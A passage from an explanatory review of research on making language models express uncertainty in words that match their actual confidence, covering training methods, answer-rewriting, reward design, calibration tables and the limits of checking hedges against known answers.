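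Training raised the larger OLMo 2's faithfulness score to 0.78, from 0.52 without hedging instructions and 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other collections of trivia questions. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. The team did not split answers into claims, because at least 98% of them contained only one, so the results don't show how the method would handle an answer with several claims, like the one about the bridge.

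Blanket hedging could score about 0.75 on this measure, only slightly below the trained model's 0.78, so the score alone cannot rule it out. The model did not hedge this way, since it used all nine words.

The score also doesn't measure how people would interpret the words, because GPT-5 judged how sure each answer sounded, using examples that contained the words from the table. When the team trained the model on nine different words, such as "good chance" instead of "quite likely", and changed the judge's examples to match, the score was 0.80. The model had learned to follow whichever table the developers chose.

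Some of the wording would confuse people. On PopQA, the larger OLMo 2 marked 54% of its answers "impossible" or "almost impossible". When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director". Low confidence was appropriate, since the model got only about 22% of these questions right, but someone who wanted a name would read the reply as a reason to reject Elsley. "My best guess is Bryan Elsley, but I'm probably wrong" would express similar doubt and still offer an answer.

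Part of this problem in the table came from the surveys, in which the average number for "impossible" was an implausible 7%. It also makes little sense to label an answer "impossible" when the model has just produced it.

### Correcting the words against right answers

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (May 2026) describes a method that rewrites a model's answers without changing the model. The method requires an answer key for some questions, and its table records how much readers disagree about each hedge.

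To build the table, the researchers had a language model insert each hedge into sentences that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home". Three small models then rated how confident each sentence sounded, giving up to 180 ratings per hedge. The researchers summarised each hedge's ratings with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its average is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, and for a given average it gets narrower as $\alpha+\beta$ grows. For example, $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$ give an average of 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, while $\alpha=70$ and $\beta=30$ give the same average with a standard deviation of 5 points.

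Next, they estimated the model's confidence in each answer and corrected it using questions with known answers. Like Li and Steyvers's formula for how readers learn, the correction multiplies the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right by one number, $w$, and adds another, $b$. With $w=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, 90% becomes 65% and 70% becomes 48%. The method then finds the five hedges whose curves are closest to the corrected confidence, and a language model uses them to rewrite the answer.

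The team tested five open models, including gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4 31B, on three sets of questions. The table shows averages across the models, with confidence estimated from 20 samples per question. Calibration error is the average gap between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right.

| | MMLU | SQuAD 2.0 | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, original answers | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.37 |
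| Calibration error, model asked to hedge | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Calibration error, rewritten answers | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| AUROC, original answers | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, model asked to hedge | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| AUROC, rewritten answers | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

Rewriting cut the calibration error by about half but helped much less with telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement between samples had an AUROC of about 0.65 on all three tests before it was put into words, so better wording could have added little.

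The researchers also tried using the wording of the original answer as the confidence estimate. Calibration error still fell by about 40%, but AUROC hardly changed, and it dropped slightly on two of the three tests. This is to be expected, because the formula changes the numbers but keeps the answers in the same order. It therefore cannot identify doubtful answers that the original wording missed.

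When the team fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to another, calibration error fell by 30% to 62%. But the models had sounded overconfident on all three sets, so lowering their confidence helped everywhere. On a subject where a model is too cautious, the same correction would increase the error.

No people read the rewritten answers. The same three small models that rated the hedges also judged the results. Their ratings correlated with human ratings at about 0.85 on a separate test, but if all three misrated a hedge in the same way, the error would affect both the table and the judging.

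### Rewarding a model for judging itself

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) train a model to state its confidence as a number first and put it into words afterwards. The model writes a confidence figure after every sentence. Training rewards figures that match how consistently the model repeats the claim, and also rewards accuracy, calibration and correct formatting.

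The model also has to predict how well it has done, by estimating the share of its figures that are within 10 points of its measured confidence. If it predicts $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, the quality of the prediction is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer is more faithful than the average of the model's other attempts, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its learning signal by $1+Z$, where $Z$ measures the prediction's accuracy. An accurate prediction doubles this part of the signal. Predicting 90% when the true share is 50% multiplies it by 1.84, so even a poor prediction lowers the multiplier only slightly.

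In June 2026, the team reported faithfulness on ten tasks, using a revised version of the score that Eikema and colleagues had used:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked to hedge | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without self-prediction | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With self-prediction, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With self-prediction, numbers turned into words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

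GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with a special prompt. The trained models also beat the score of about 0.75 that a model could get by hedging every answer.

Liu and colleagues report that self-prediction improves results by up to 63%. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, for which ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered the score. For the other three models they tested, the improvement was about 9%.

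An earlier training stage also weakens the evidence of transfer. Although the reinforcement learning used only PopQA questions, the team had already trained each model on 200 examples from each of the ten tasks, with measured confidence figures. Without that earlier stage, Qwen3-8B averaged about 0.69 instead of 0.83, though Llama still scored about 0.8.

A second model turns the numbers into words. It picks from hedges that people have rated, grouped into bands 5 points wide, and avoids repeating itself. Three graduate students compared the results with those of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning on 120 examples. They preferred the new wording at least 95% of the time for its variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. The study did not test whether the hedges helped them decide which answers to trust.

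### Choosing the words

More words preserve finer distinctions, but the benefit shrinks quickly. If confidence is spread evenly, five equal bands lose 4% of the resolution, the nine-word table loses 1.4%, and twenty bands lose 0.25%. Confidence estimates are also too rough for very narrow bands. If a model would repeat a claim 65% of the time, an estimate from ten samples will typically be off by about 15 points, enough to change "likely" to "possible" or "quite likely".

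Using more hedges also makes each one rarer, so readers take longer to learn what it means. Liu and colleagues give the rewriting model up to 20 hedges for the same 5-point band. The variety improves the prose, but a reader who sees "I believe" in one sentence and "my understanding is" in the next can't tell whether the model's confidence has changed. A developer who wants readers to learn the words should probably accept some repetition.

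Developers also have to choose whose meanings the table should follow. Average human meanings suit a public chatbot because most of its users will never read a list of definitions. But these averages reflect the public's loose usage, and people disagree widely about what the words mean. With the nine-word table, "certain" can describe a claim with 91% confidence. Claims at that level would be wrong about one time in eleven even if the confidence were well calibrated. An official scale makes more sense for users who already know it, such as intelligence analysts.

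Numbers avoid most of this disagreement. In tests by Eikema and colleagues, a version that produced numbers was slightly more faithful than the one that produced words (0.81 against 0.78 on PopQA). A method that computes the number first can print "likely (about 65%)" with almost no extra computation, and people understand official terms better with the numbers beside them. But "65%" looks more exact than an estimate from ten or twenty samples can be.

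Developers also have to decide whether to mark claims the model is highly confident in. Putting "it is certain that" before every date in a biography would be tiresome, and leaving those claims plain would make the remaining hedges stand out. But a plain sentence must then always mean high confidence. This isn't reliably true of current models, as GPT-5's unhedged answers to science questions showed. A missing hedge could also mean that the system failed to estimate its confidence.

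Finally, training can push a model towards one safe middle word. Liu and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning tends to make a model's output repetitive, and that faithfulness scores do not penalise repeated hedges. Their remedy is to train the confidence numbers first and vary the words later. This prevents repetitive wording, but if the numbers bunched around 60%, the model would still hedge nearly everything to the same degree.

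The logarithmic reward that Band and colleagues used is a better safeguard. Suppose half of a model's answers have a 90% chance of being right and half have a 50% chance. If the model's wording leads readers to give every answer 70%, the readers are perfectly calibrated and the average reward is −0.61. If its wording leads them to give the first half 90% and the second half 50%, the average reward rises to −0.51. Developers who use another reward can check for the same problem by counting how often the model uses each uncertainty word and measuring AUROC on questions with known answers.

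### When the model is badly informed

A consistent vocabulary could make a model's factual errors more persuasive. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that faithful hedges can still mislead people if the model's beliefs are wrong. Suppose the bridge opened in 1934 but the model has learned 1932. All ten extra answers repeat the mistake, so the method turns a plain false statement into "It is certain that the bridge opened in 1932". A reader who has found the model's hedges dependable on other subjects then has more reason to believe the wrong date.

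This objection is strongest against methods that match words only to the model's internal confidence. A method that also uses known answers can weaken the wording if the model is often confidently wrong. But it could not single out the false date, because it applies the same correction to all claims with the same estimated confidence.

The objection does not favour inconsistent wording, though. A model that chose hedges carelessly would also sound certain about some false claims, and readers could not learn to correct for its errors as they can for consistent overconfidence. Developers can also correct consistent overconfidence by checking how often the claims made with each word turn out to be true.

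Suppose a developer defines "very likely" as 80% to 90% and checks 200 claims that the model described that way, half about geography and half about medicine. Only 120 of them, or 60%, are right, so the model is overconfident on average. But 90 of the geography claims are right, compared with only 30 of the medical ones. Replacing "very likely" with "likely" everywhere would therefore understate the model's reliability in geography and still overstate it in medicine. The developer needs to correct each subject separately, either by changing the word or by fitting a number to each word's record, as in VOCAL.

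This kind of check needs plenty of data. If "certain" should mean 95%, about 5 of 100 claims marked with it should be wrong. Ten errors would be strong evidence of overconfidence, since a calibrated model would make at least that many only about 3% of the time. Two errors in 20 claims is the same error rate but much weaker evidence, since a calibrated model would make two or more about a quarter of the time. There may never be enough cases to check rare words or specialised subjects, and each new version of the model needs a new check.

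The check also requires a reliable way to tell which claims are true. Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2040, and a language model used as the grader may make the same error it is supposed to catch. Even a thorough check with a perfect answer key shows only how often the claims marked with a given word are true. If 95 of 100 claims marked "certain" are true, the model has used the word correctly, but it will still give the wrong year to the next reader who asks about the bridge.
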